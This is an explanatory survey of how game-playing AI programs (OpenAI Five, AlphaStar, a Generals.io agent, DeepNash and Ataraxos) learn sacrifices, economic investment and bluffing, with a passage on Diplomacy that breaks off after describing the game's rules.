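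For other engines, sacrifices have actually been counted. Stefan Pohl, who runs large tests of chess programs, wrote a tool called EAS to measure how aggressively they play. It scores an engine on the share of games it wins with a sacrifice, its short wins and its unnecessary draws. Pohl (2025), in *EAS-Tool V6.0 released*, adds a bonus for early sacrifices, those made before half the average length of a win.

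In Pohl's *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool*, the engine Revenge 1.0 won 31% of its games with a sacrifice, while the later Revenge 3.0 won 13% that way. Such a large difference between two versions of one engine makes it risky to generalise about a whole type of engine. Stockfish 16 had the highest overall score at the time, just ahead of Revenge 1.0, so a high score didn't require AlphaZero's kind of search.

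The developer of another engine, Willow, noted that Stockfish and the strong commercial engine Torch were far ahead of the rest, and objected that the tool seemed to measure largely how well an engine punishes tactical mistakes. A strong engine playing weaker ones gets many chances to win with a combination, and those wins raise its score even if it never makes a positional sacrifice. The sacrifice figures also cover only games that the engine won, so they don't measure how often its sacrifices fail.

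AlphaZero does not always give up material for a later advantage. Tomašev and colleagues also trained it on a version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces. About 1% of these captures took its own queen, mostly for no reason in positions that were already won. Like AlphaGo's slack moves, these queen captures did no harm.

A fair count of AlphaZero's sacrifices would have to exclude such moves, separate combinations from positional sacrifices, and include draws and losses. It would also have to count Stockfish's sacrifices in the same games. Anyone could do this with the 210 match games DeepMind has released, although the results would depend on how DeepMind selected those games.

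## Economy and long plans in real-time games: OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and their successors, 2018 to 2026

A chess player starts with a full set of pieces and can only lose them or promote pawns. In a real-time strategy game, players start with very little and gather resources to build workers, buildings and armies, all acting at the same time instead of taking turns. *Macro strategy* covers slow decisions about economy (how many workers to build), expansion (when to take new ground) and technology (which stronger units or weapons to work towards). *Tactical execution* is the moment-to-moment control of units, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of a fight.

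Sacrifice in these games is mostly investment. Suppose a worker and a soldier each cost 50 minerals, and a worker gathers one mineral a second. A player who builds ten workers instead of ten soldiers has a weaker army at first. After 50 seconds the workers have gathered enough for ten soldiers, and after 100 seconds enough for twenty. If the opponent attacks in the first 50 seconds, the player may lose before the workers have earned back their cost.

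### OpenAI Five and its reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers march along three paths, called lanes, and heroes kill them for gold and experience. Players spend gold on items that make their heroes stronger, but collecting it takes time away from attacking.

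A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five, the program OpenAI trained from 2018 to 2019, chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. The program used no search. Five copies of one policy network, each with its own memory of the game so far, controlled its five heroes. The network learned from self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

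A single reward after 20,000 decisions gives very little guidance about the first thousand. OpenAI therefore used *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards for events that usually help a team win. Some of the weights were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
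| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

Over the course of training, OpenAI moved from mostly individual rewards to splitting every reward equally among the five heroes. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so much stronger during a game that training would otherwise have concentrated on the late stages. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks earned each hero a reward of only 0.78, compared with 5 for winning.

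These reward weights already encoded some strategy. Destroying an outermost tower earned the team a total reward of 5 × 2.25 = 11.25, as much as gaining 1,875 gold. A team that gave up 1,000 gold to destroy one was immediately ahead in reward, whether or not the tower helped it win later. Buying items carried no penalty, because spending gold did not cancel the reward for gaining it.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small test in which the only reward came from winning or losing. The program learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but needed many more games than with the full set of rewards. It coordinated fights well near the end of a game but played less effectively at the beginning, when the reward was furthest away.

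### Raising the discount factor

According to OpenAI (2018), the training run raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to about five minutes. OpenAI later raised it further. At 7.5 decisions a second, the three values compare as follows:

| Discount factor | Half-life | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 5 minutes away | Weight of a reward 30 minutes away |
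|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes | 0.70 | 0.12 |

With a discount factor of 0.998, an attack that pays off five minutes later counts for about a hundredth of its full value, so OpenAI Five would almost always prefer to collect gold. Even at the highest setting, a win half an hour away kept only 12% of its value, so early in a game the program still depended mainly on intermediate rewards.

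Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with several different horizons, including the original one. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting agent. This held up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They began with a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to have long plans that a longer horizon could improve.

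The last increase in the horizon, to 14 minutes, was probably unnecessary. In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the environment and kept its horizon at six minutes or less. This agent won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Training split each game into slices of 256 decisions, or 34 seconds, and adjusted the network's memory over only 16 decisions, about two seconds. At the end of each slice, the value function estimated the rewards still to come. A payoff ten minutes away could therefore affect an early decision only through a long chain of estimates, as in the one-step update for Toll.

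### Giving up a lane

Each team in Dota 2 has a *safe lane*, a side lane where its heroes can usually collect gold at less risk. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to take control of the opponent's, which moved the fighting to the side that was harder for the opponent to defend. Professional teams had adopted the same tactic a few years earlier, but OpenAI Five found it without data from human games. The commentator Blitz said he had learned the tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him.

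OpenAI also noticed that the program gave up gold to gather its heroes and attack towers, and took this as a sign that it was optimising over a long horizon. The reward for towers is a simpler explanation, because the program received it as soon as a tower fell. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so taking gold away from the opponent raised the program's reward almost at once. The exchange of lanes did sacrifice safe income, but the program could be rewarded for it well before the game ended.

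The change in OpenAI Five's style during training is better evidence that it learned to plan further ahead. Early on, its five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but wasted the gold in the other two lanes. It won in under 20 minutes if the early fights went well, and otherwise often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later it concentrated gold on its strongest heroes, and when it was behind, it avoided fights and gathered resources instead.

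OpenAI Five's results against strong teams fit this account. In the 12 games that Berner and colleagues list up to August 2018, it won seven, all within 32 minutes, and lost the other five, all after more than 35 minutes. In October 2018 it beat the professional Team Lithium in two games of over 48 minutes. But the opponents and rules varied, and a team that falls behind early can take a long time to lose.

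Even the final version of OpenAI Five used powerful abilities with long recharge times more readily than human players, who often save them in case a better moment comes.

### Plans in the network's memory

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans inside the program by training small networks to predict, from its memory alone, which enemy buildings each hero would help to destroy. The predictions were often right 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In another, they predicted the destruction of a tower in the enemy base, but dropped that prediction when an enemy hero came to defend it.

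Raiman and colleagues interpret this as planning. But the memory contains information about the heroes' positions, and a good human spectator can also predict an attack from those positions. The predictions may therefore show where the game was heading without showing that the program chose a target in advance and acted to reach it.

The program may have been able to look further ahead than 30 to 90 seconds. The small networks learned to output a high number for events about to happen and lower numbers for more distant ones. For an event five minutes away, the correct output was only 0.08, so a plan that far ahead would have been hard to detect.

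### OG and the public games

OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. OpenAI then wrote that the program needed more training and bug fixes, and that its remaining scripted parts had to be removed. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

Both matches used a restricted version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and the 2019 version still bought items by following a script. The program therefore learned how to earn gold and when to fight for it, but people had decided what most of the gold would buy.

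Over four days in April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That total includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Excluding those, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, so not many found a weakness they could use in that time.

### AlphaStar and the human build orders

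In StarCraft II, two players each begin with a small base and a few workers, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. DeepMind's program AlphaStar used no search during play (*AI and Wargaming*, 2020).

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They used no discount, so that the reward would exactly match the goal of winning. But random exploration would hardly ever discover a new long-term strategy. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. To use aircraft, it has to spend resources on the right buildings, wait, build the aircraft and then control them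 well. If it gets only part of this sequence right, it has used up the resources and gained nothing, so training steers it back to ground units.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained the resulting network with reinforcement learning, penalising it throughout for moving away from human play.

The main agents also received a *build-order statistic*, which listed the first 20 units and buildings from a human game and summarised what that player built later. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for following it. The reward was higher when fewer changes were needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one. An agent could therefore practise an opening with aircraft many times before it was good enough to win with one. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes that this matters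 most at the start of a game, when there is little combat to learn from. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which reimplemented the method, describes the statistic as putting human strategic knowledge directly into the policy.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed. They trained agents in a simplified setting, with one map and Protoss on both sides:

| Training | Elo rating |
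|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the build-order statistic | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" opponent was rated 418 on this scale, well above the agent that had no human data. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points by itself, enough to win about 62% of games against the agent that only imitated. Adding the penalty and the statistic to keep the agent using human strategies raised the rating by another 520 points. Human players therefore supplied much of AlphaStar's range of strategies, and reinforcement learning made it far better at choosing and carrying them out. These test runs were shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so the agent without human data might have improved with more time.

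### A league of exploiters

An investment is good only if the opponent can't punish it. Self-play alone may not teach this well, because the program's latest version may no longer use the early attacks that punish a greedy economy. StarCraft strategies can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

DeepMind therefore trained a *league* of 12 agents. Three were *main agents*, one for each race. Three *main exploiters* played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat every agent in the league. An exploiter could win with a single trick without being good at the game in general, and the main agents then had to learn to stop it.

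The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents, and had created almost 900 players after 44 days. A main agent played itself in 35% of its games. In another 50% it played frozen players, which the league chose with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's win rate against that player and p is a constant. If p = 2, a player that the main agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The remaining games were mostly against past exploiters and older main agents that it could no longer beat.

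### Did AlphaStar win by strategy or by execution?

An early version of AlphaStar played two of the world's top players in January 2019, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). Packt Hub names them as TLO and MaNa and reports that AlphaStar beat both. A natural objection was that the program had won by execution, because software can give precise orders in several places at once in a way no person can. For the later version, DeepMind made AlphaStar move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, as people do, and tightened the limits on its actions to at most 22 different actions in any five seconds.

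This version played anonymously on the official online ladder. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar was therefore not superhuman. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so the ratings don't show how it would have done against someone who studied its play over many games. A version trained only to imitate people averaged 3,699, above 84% of players.

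Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on actions in their simplified setting. Agents with a much lower limit played considerably worse, so execution clearly mattered. Agents with a higher limit also played worse, which is evidence that AlphaStar did not depend only on speed. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents spent more of their training refining small fights and less learning different strategies.

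Viewers of the January games had noticed that AlphaStar often built more workers than its base could fully employ, another sign of economic foresight. An extra worker brings in less than earlier ones and leaves the army smaller for a while, but it can replace a worker that the opponent kills or move to a new base immediately. Professionals usually stopped earlier, so AlphaStar probably didn't learn the habit by copying them. But it could have learned from its results that extra workers help, without planning how to use them in a particular game.

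AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both relied partly on human knowledge, not just on learning from wins, for their in-game investments. OpenAI's programmers wrote the order in which heroes bought items, and AlphaStar practised human build orders.

### Generals.io: learning to invest without human games

According to Zhang and colleagues, the league's three types of agent also greatly increased the resources needed for training, and *TStarBot-X* needed more than ten days for a single training period of its exploiters. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether a real-time strategy program could do without such a league.

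Generals.io is a much simpler game, played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, most of which are hidden from each player. A player wins by capturing the square that holds the opponent's *general*. Each side makes one move every half second, so a program can't win by giving more orders than a person.

The clearest investment is capturing a *castle*, a neutral square defended by 40 to 50 units. The player loses one unit for each defender. The castle then produces one unit every other turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns, or 40 to 50 seconds, to replace those losses. Until then, the player has a smaller army and is easier to attack. Straka and colleagues' training games lasted about 730 turns on average, so a castle taken on turn 100 could produce about 315 units, roughly seven times the number lost in taking it.

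A player loses no units by moving onto an empty square of ordinary land, but the move spreads the army out. Each square taken this way produces one unit whenever the turn count reaches a multiple of 50. Land taken just before then produces its first unit almost immediately, though an army spread too thinly can't stop a concentrated attack.

The agent started from a random network and learned without human games, always playing against the current version of itself. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a discount factor of 1. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

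Over two months on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated people on the ladder: Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu 32–18. The record against shimatetsu is less conclusive, because an equal player would do at least that well about 3% of the time, but together with the standings it is strong evidence that the agent is superhuman.

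Straka and colleagues tested only one of the earlier aids, reward shaping, in a controlled comparison. Agents with shaped rewards were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours of training and 90 points ahead after 48. Shaping therefore sped up learning, but the final agent, which trained on roughly ten times as many frames, became superhuman without it. The same group's previous agent, by contrast, settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit when it trained without shaping, and the shaped version beat it in 71.9% of games. As with the early OpenAI Five, attacking too soon may have been a stage that more training would have corrected.

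The agent's success also shows that human games, a league and a pool of past opponents aren't necessary in Generals.io. Straka and colleagues left them out, so nobody knows whether they would have made the agent stronger or its training faster.

Training still required one aid, a gradual increase in the distance between the two generals. At the normal distance of at least 17 steps, an untrained agent almost never stumbled on the enemy general, and so had no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, so that the agent could learn to win short games first and extend what it had learned to longer ones. A similar curriculum might not be enough in StarCraft, where an agent has to discover the long series of purchases that leads to aircraft. Generals.io requires nothing comparable because it has only one kind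 of unit and no technology to develop.

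## Hidden pieces in Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos, 2022 to 2026

In the board game Stratego, both players see where every piece stands, but neither knows what the opponent's pieces are. In Generals.io, by contrast, players can't see most of the map, but all the units are alike.

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. Six are Bombs and one is the Flag, and these never move. The other 33 have ranks from 1 (the Spy) to 10 (the Marshal). Players take turns moving one piece by one square, except that Scouts (rank 2) can cross any number of empty squares. Moving onto an enemy piece is an attack. Both players then see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. The two main exceptions are that a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it, and a Bomb beats every attacker except a Miner (rank 3). A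 player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent without a move.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements of one player's Stratego pieces at more than 10^33. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, so Libratus and Pluribus could work out a strategy for all of them at once, but no program can do that for every arrangement in Stratego.

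### What a capture gives away

Suppose Blue's General (rank 9), which Red has not identified, stands next to a Red Captain (rank 6) that Blue has identified. Taking the Captain wins a useful piece but shows Red where the General is. Red can then send the Marshal after the General and keep weaker pieces out of its way. Red's two Colonels (rank 8) can also attack Blue's other pieces with less risk, because Red now knows that none of them is the General.

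Information is therefore valuable in itself, and players can trade material for it or trade it for material. A player who leaves the Captain alone passes up material to keep information hidden. Attacking an unknown piece with a Scout often loses the Scout but reveals what the piece is. Even an ordinary move reveals information, because a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag.

### DeepNash's learning rule

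DeepNash, a DeepMind program, learned Stratego entirely from self-play, including how to arrange its pieces. Its policy network chooses each move from the current position, without search (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

DeepNash also has no explicit model of its opponent. For each hidden enemy piece, the network receives only the probabilities that follow from the rules and the pieces already revealed. Early in the game, an unknown piece that has moved one square has a 1/33 probability of being the Marshal, however boldly the opponent has played it. The network has to infer anything more from the last 40 moves. It also receives the same kind of probabilities for its own pieces, calculated from what the opponent has seen, so its input shows how much of its army is still hidden.

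Ordinary self-play has trouble with hidden information, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time. But if the first player favours heads, the second learns to play tails, the first then switches to tails, and the cycle continues. Counterfactual regret minimisation deals with this by averaging all the strategies it has used, but with large neural networks this averaging requires a lot of computation or is inaccurate.

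DeepNash's rule, *Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), makes the current strategy settle down instead. It repeats three steps:

1. *Reward transformation.* The algorithm picks a reference policy π_reg and changes the reward r for a player who chooses action a while the opponent chooses b to

   r − η log(π(a)/π_reg(a)) + η log(π′(b)/π′_reg(b))

   where π and π′ are the two players' current policies and η sets the strength of the change. The first logarithm penalises a player for choosing an action more often than the reference does. The second gives that penalty to the opponent, so one side's gain is still the other's loss.
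2. *Dynamics.* Each player raises the probability of actions that earn more than their current average under the new reward. With the penalty, this process no longer circles but converges to a single fixed point.
3. *Update.* The fixed point becomes the new reference policy, and the algorithm returns to step 1.

In Perolat and colleagues' example, both players start with a reference policy that plays heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. The first two rows below give their figures, and the other two follow from the same equations.

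| | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| First fixed point | 0.896 | 0.263 |
| Second fixed point | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Third fixed point | 0.48 | 0.50 |

At the first fixed point, the first player still plays heads far too often. Against an opponent who plays heads 26.3% of the time, heads loses an average of 0.47 and tails wins 0.47. But the reference almost never plays tails, so the penalty for tails is 0.2 × ln(0.104/0.001) = 0.93. After the penalty, both choices are worth about −0.45, so the player has no reason to change. Once the reference moves to this fixed point, the penalty for tails is much smaller, so the next fixed point is closer to playing heads half the time.

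In Stratego, DeepNash went through this cycle with a deep network and about 5.5 billion games. Training used complete games, without discounting later rewards, and worked backwards from the last move, so the result could directly affect an early decision. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had to estimate the rest of the game after every 34 seconds of play. The convergence proof covers only the exact algorithm, not a network that approximates it. Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against DeepNash.

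### Third place on Gravon

In April 2022, DeepNash played for two weeks on the online games site Gravon. It won 42 of 50 ranked games, which put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs.

For these games, DeepMind added several corrections to the network's choices. The network gave most blunders a small probability instead of zero, and a game can last many hundreds of moves. With a 0.1% chance of a blunder on each turn, the chance of at least one in 500 turns is 39%, so an opponent could benefit just by waiting. DeepNash therefore discarded moves with a probability below 3%. It also used a two-step look-ahead to remove obvious mistakes, which affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns on Gravon.

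DeepMind also tried to correct DeepNash's lack of urgency. DeepNash would move a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, and sometimes drew games it could have won. Under Gravon's rules, a game ended in a draw after 200 moves without an attack, and the network's input included r, the fraction of those moves already used. DeepMind replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)², so that after 100 moves without an attack the network received 0.75 instead of 0.5.

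A third correction, written by people, made DeepNash's bluffs more convincing. For example, it ruled out that a piece was the Spy if the piece had passed up a chance to attack an identified Marshal, on the assumption that a Spy would always attack. Perolat and colleagues observed that this rule helped mainly by tracking what people could infer about DeepNash's own pieces, which prevented some inconsistent bluffs. A Scout that had already passed up the Marshal could no longer pose as the Spy.

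### Material and secrets in the published positions

In the best-known position, DeepNash had lost a Major (rank 7) and a Colonel, while its human opponent still had every piece of rank 7 or above. But DeepNash had identified five of those seven pieces: the Marshal, the General, a Colonel and two Majors. The opponent had identified none of DeepNash's remaining pieces, and only two of them had moved. DeepNash's value function gave 0.403 on a scale from −1 to +1, which corresponds to a (1 + 0.403)/2 = 70% chance of winning. DeepNash won the game.

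This is good evidence that the value function counts information as well as material, because an evaluation based on material alone would have put DeepNash behind. It is weaker evidence of a deliberate sacrifice. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's article about the program, says that DeepNash "sacrificed" the two pieces, but the research paper only says that it lost them. A player who loses a Colonel in an unlucky attack also learns what beat it, so telling a sacrifice from an unlucky loss would require DeepNash's estimates from before the attacks. Neither account gives those estimates or reports how long it took to recover the material.

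In a second game, DeepNash could have taken a Captain with its General. Its policy gave some probability to three other moves and none to the capture. Perolat and colleagues think it probably declined the capture to keep the General hidden. That would mean forgoing one Captain, but they show only a single position, so it is unknown how long DeepNash would have to wait for any benefit. A direct test would be to give the network the same position with the General already revealed. If it then took the Captain, secrecy would be the likely reason it declined before.

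DeepNash risked even less in its clearest bluff, when it chased a known Colonel with a Scout that the opponent had not identified. Only a General or a Marshal can safely chase a Colonel, and DeepNash had already lost its General, so the opponent had good reason to think the piece was the Marshal. The opponent led it towards a Spy, the one piece that could have captured a Marshal and survived. The Spy attacked and lost to the Scout. DeepNash had risked one Scout, of the eight each side starts with, and with the Spy gone its real Marshal was much safer for the rest of the game.

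DeepNash also did the reverse, making a strong piece look weak, much like slow-playing a strong hand in poker. It moved its hidden Marshal like a weaker piece, and the opponent was fooled, perhaps thinking it was a Spy approaching their own Marshal. The opponent attacked with a Colonel and lost it. DeepNash gave up no material, and its Marshal stayed hidden only until the attack.

In another game, DeepNash brought a hidden Scout close to the enemy Marshal, as a player might do with a Spy. An enemy Lieutenant (rank 5) could have taken the Scout and exposed the bluff, but the bluff again brought a quick gain when DeepNash's Major captured the Lieutenant a few moves later.

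Perolat and colleagues picked these positions from the games on Gravon, and they note that words like "bluffing" describe how a human observer might see the moves. The positions show that DeepNash could make such moves against people, but not how often it did or how often it lost a piece that way. A single chase by a Scout also doesn't show whether DeepNash bluffed in the right proportion to chases by its real Marshal.

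### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford built Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. The paper about it appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos started from random play and learned only from self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training penalises the moving network for departing from a fixed reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Sokota and colleagues began with a strong penalty and large changes to the network, and reduced both during training. If they reduced the penalty too quickly, the network became predictable early and had little capacity left to learn.

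A third network, the *belief network*, learned from the finished program's self-play games to predict what hidden pieces are. It therefore takes into account how a piece has moved, not just which pieces are still missing. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it in a short search:

1. The belief network generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. Ataraxos plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 plies. Each starts with one of its legal moves, and the moving network then plays both sides.
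3. It averages the value estimates at the end of the continuations to get a value q for each legal move.
4. It changes its move probabilities once, as if q had come from another round of training, and draws its move from the result.

With the settings used in the matches, the new probability of a move is proportional to

(e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where ρ is the reference policy's probability for the move and π is the moving network's. Suppose these are the same for two moves. If the search values one of them 0.02 higher, which is one percentage point in the chance of winning, Ataraxos plays it 71% of the time when choosing between the two. If the difference is 0.1, it plays the better move 99% of the time. Ataraxos therefore stays unpredictable when moves are nearly equal but avoids clear mistakes.

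The term π^0.02 keeps the search close to the network's own policy. Without it, a difference of 0.02 between two moves would make the better one 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 that the moving network achieved with no search. They attribute the drop to the search exploiting quirks of its own moving network that real opponents don't share. Pluribus avoided the same kind of error by letting its imagined opponents change their strategies.

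The search adds 123 rating points, so most of the program's strength comes from the network. The search covers forty plies, which is only 20 moves for each side in a game that often takes hundreds. When Ataraxos keeps a piece hidden for longer than that, the search does not reach the payoff, so the decision has to depend on the value function.

### Ataraxos against the best players

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, with a bonus for each win or draw. He knew Ataraxos's strategy would not change, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

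If the games had been independent, a player equal to Niemeijer would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing at least this well in the 16 decisive games. They weren't independent, because Niemeijer could adapt, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, requires more bluffing and slow-playing, according to Sokota and colleagues. They trained a separate version of Ataraxos for it. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so Ataraxos played the first three series with only its moving network.

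| Opponent (world ranking) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

An equal player would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games more than a quarter of the time, so the third series is weak evidence by itself. The four series together leave little doubt that Ataraxos is stronger. Niemeijer also lost by a wider margin in the second series, although he had already played 50 games against a similar program.

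### Bluffs and withheld strength

Players who watched Ataraxos said its pieces were unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. They said it used some bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider far too risky. They also thought it was better than people at playing when the opponent had more information. In DeepNash's best-known position, by contrast, DeepNash had more information than its opponent but less material.

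Ataraxos also tends to keep its Scouts until late in the game. A Scout can identify an enemy piece at any time, so keeping one means doing without that information now. Later, when fewer pieces are left, a player may need a Scout to check whether a particular piece is dangerous. This looks more like long-term patience than DeepNash's bluffs, which paid off within a short exchange.

Ataraxos also makes a small sacrifice in its initial setup, where it surrounds its Flag with Bombs only about two thirds of the time. An unprotected Flag is easier to capture, but an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs can't be sure that the Flag is behind it. DeepNash occasionally left its Flag unprotected too, and the former world champion Vincent de Boer, who worked on DeepNash, agreed that this makes the endgame harder for the opponent.

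Ataraxos is also more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening. It did so in game 11 against Niemeijer, when advancing had a negative expected value. A draw counts as 0, so waiting was the better choice even without a later reward.

All this comes from players' impressions, and Sokota and colleagues don't count how often Ataraxos bluffed or how often its bluffs failed. But AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* publishes all 20 games of the main series, including the loss and the draws, so anyone can look for both failed and successful bluffs.

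### DeepNash after Ataraxos

DeepNash's third place on Gravon seems less impressive than it did in 2022, given Ataraxos's success and the closer look at DeepNash that came with it. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that the site's final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable weakness. DeepNash was an expert player but not a superhuman one, since it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, including losses to Niemeijer and most of the other top-ranked players it met.

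| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search | only to remove blunders | 1,000 continuations of 40 plies |
| Estimate of hidden pieces | from the rules and a few hand-written assumptions | from a trained network |

The cost of DeepNash is a rough estimate, based partly on one researcher's memory that training took two to three months, but the gap between its cost and that of Ataraxos is far too large for this uncertainty to matter. Perolat and colleagues left search out of DeepNash because Stratego was too large for the methods of the time. Ataraxos showed that a simple search was possible, but search can't be the main reason for its success, because the Barrage network won three series without it.

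DeepNash may not have needed its special learning rule. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared learning methods in more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on counterfactual regret or one of two other ideas from game theory did no better than generic methods that shift probability towards actions with better results. This weakens the case that games with hidden information need specialised algorithms.

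R-NaD still has the stronger theoretical guarantee. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that R-NaD provably converges to an equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent, the rule behind Ataraxos's search step, is only guaranteed to reach a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players still make mistakes but make worse ones less often. Ataraxos nevertheless played much better than DeepNash, which uses R-NaD, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how well a large network will play after limited training.

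DeepNash's bluffs are still real examples of a program using hidden pieces, but its opponents were weaker than its ranking suggested. Ataraxos's results are better evidence that such bluffing holds up against the best human players, who had many games in which to detect it. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

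## Alliances and broken promises in Diplomacy: Cicero and after, 2022 to 2026

In Stratego, players can mislead each other only through how they arrange and move their pieces, but in the board game Diplomacy they can also lie. Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are *supply centres*. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright.

On each spring and autumn turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously, one for each army or fleet. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so a player makes little progress alone. Players therefore ask their neighbours for support, but nothing obliges a neighbour to keep a promise, and a player discovers a broken one only after the orders have taken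 effect.

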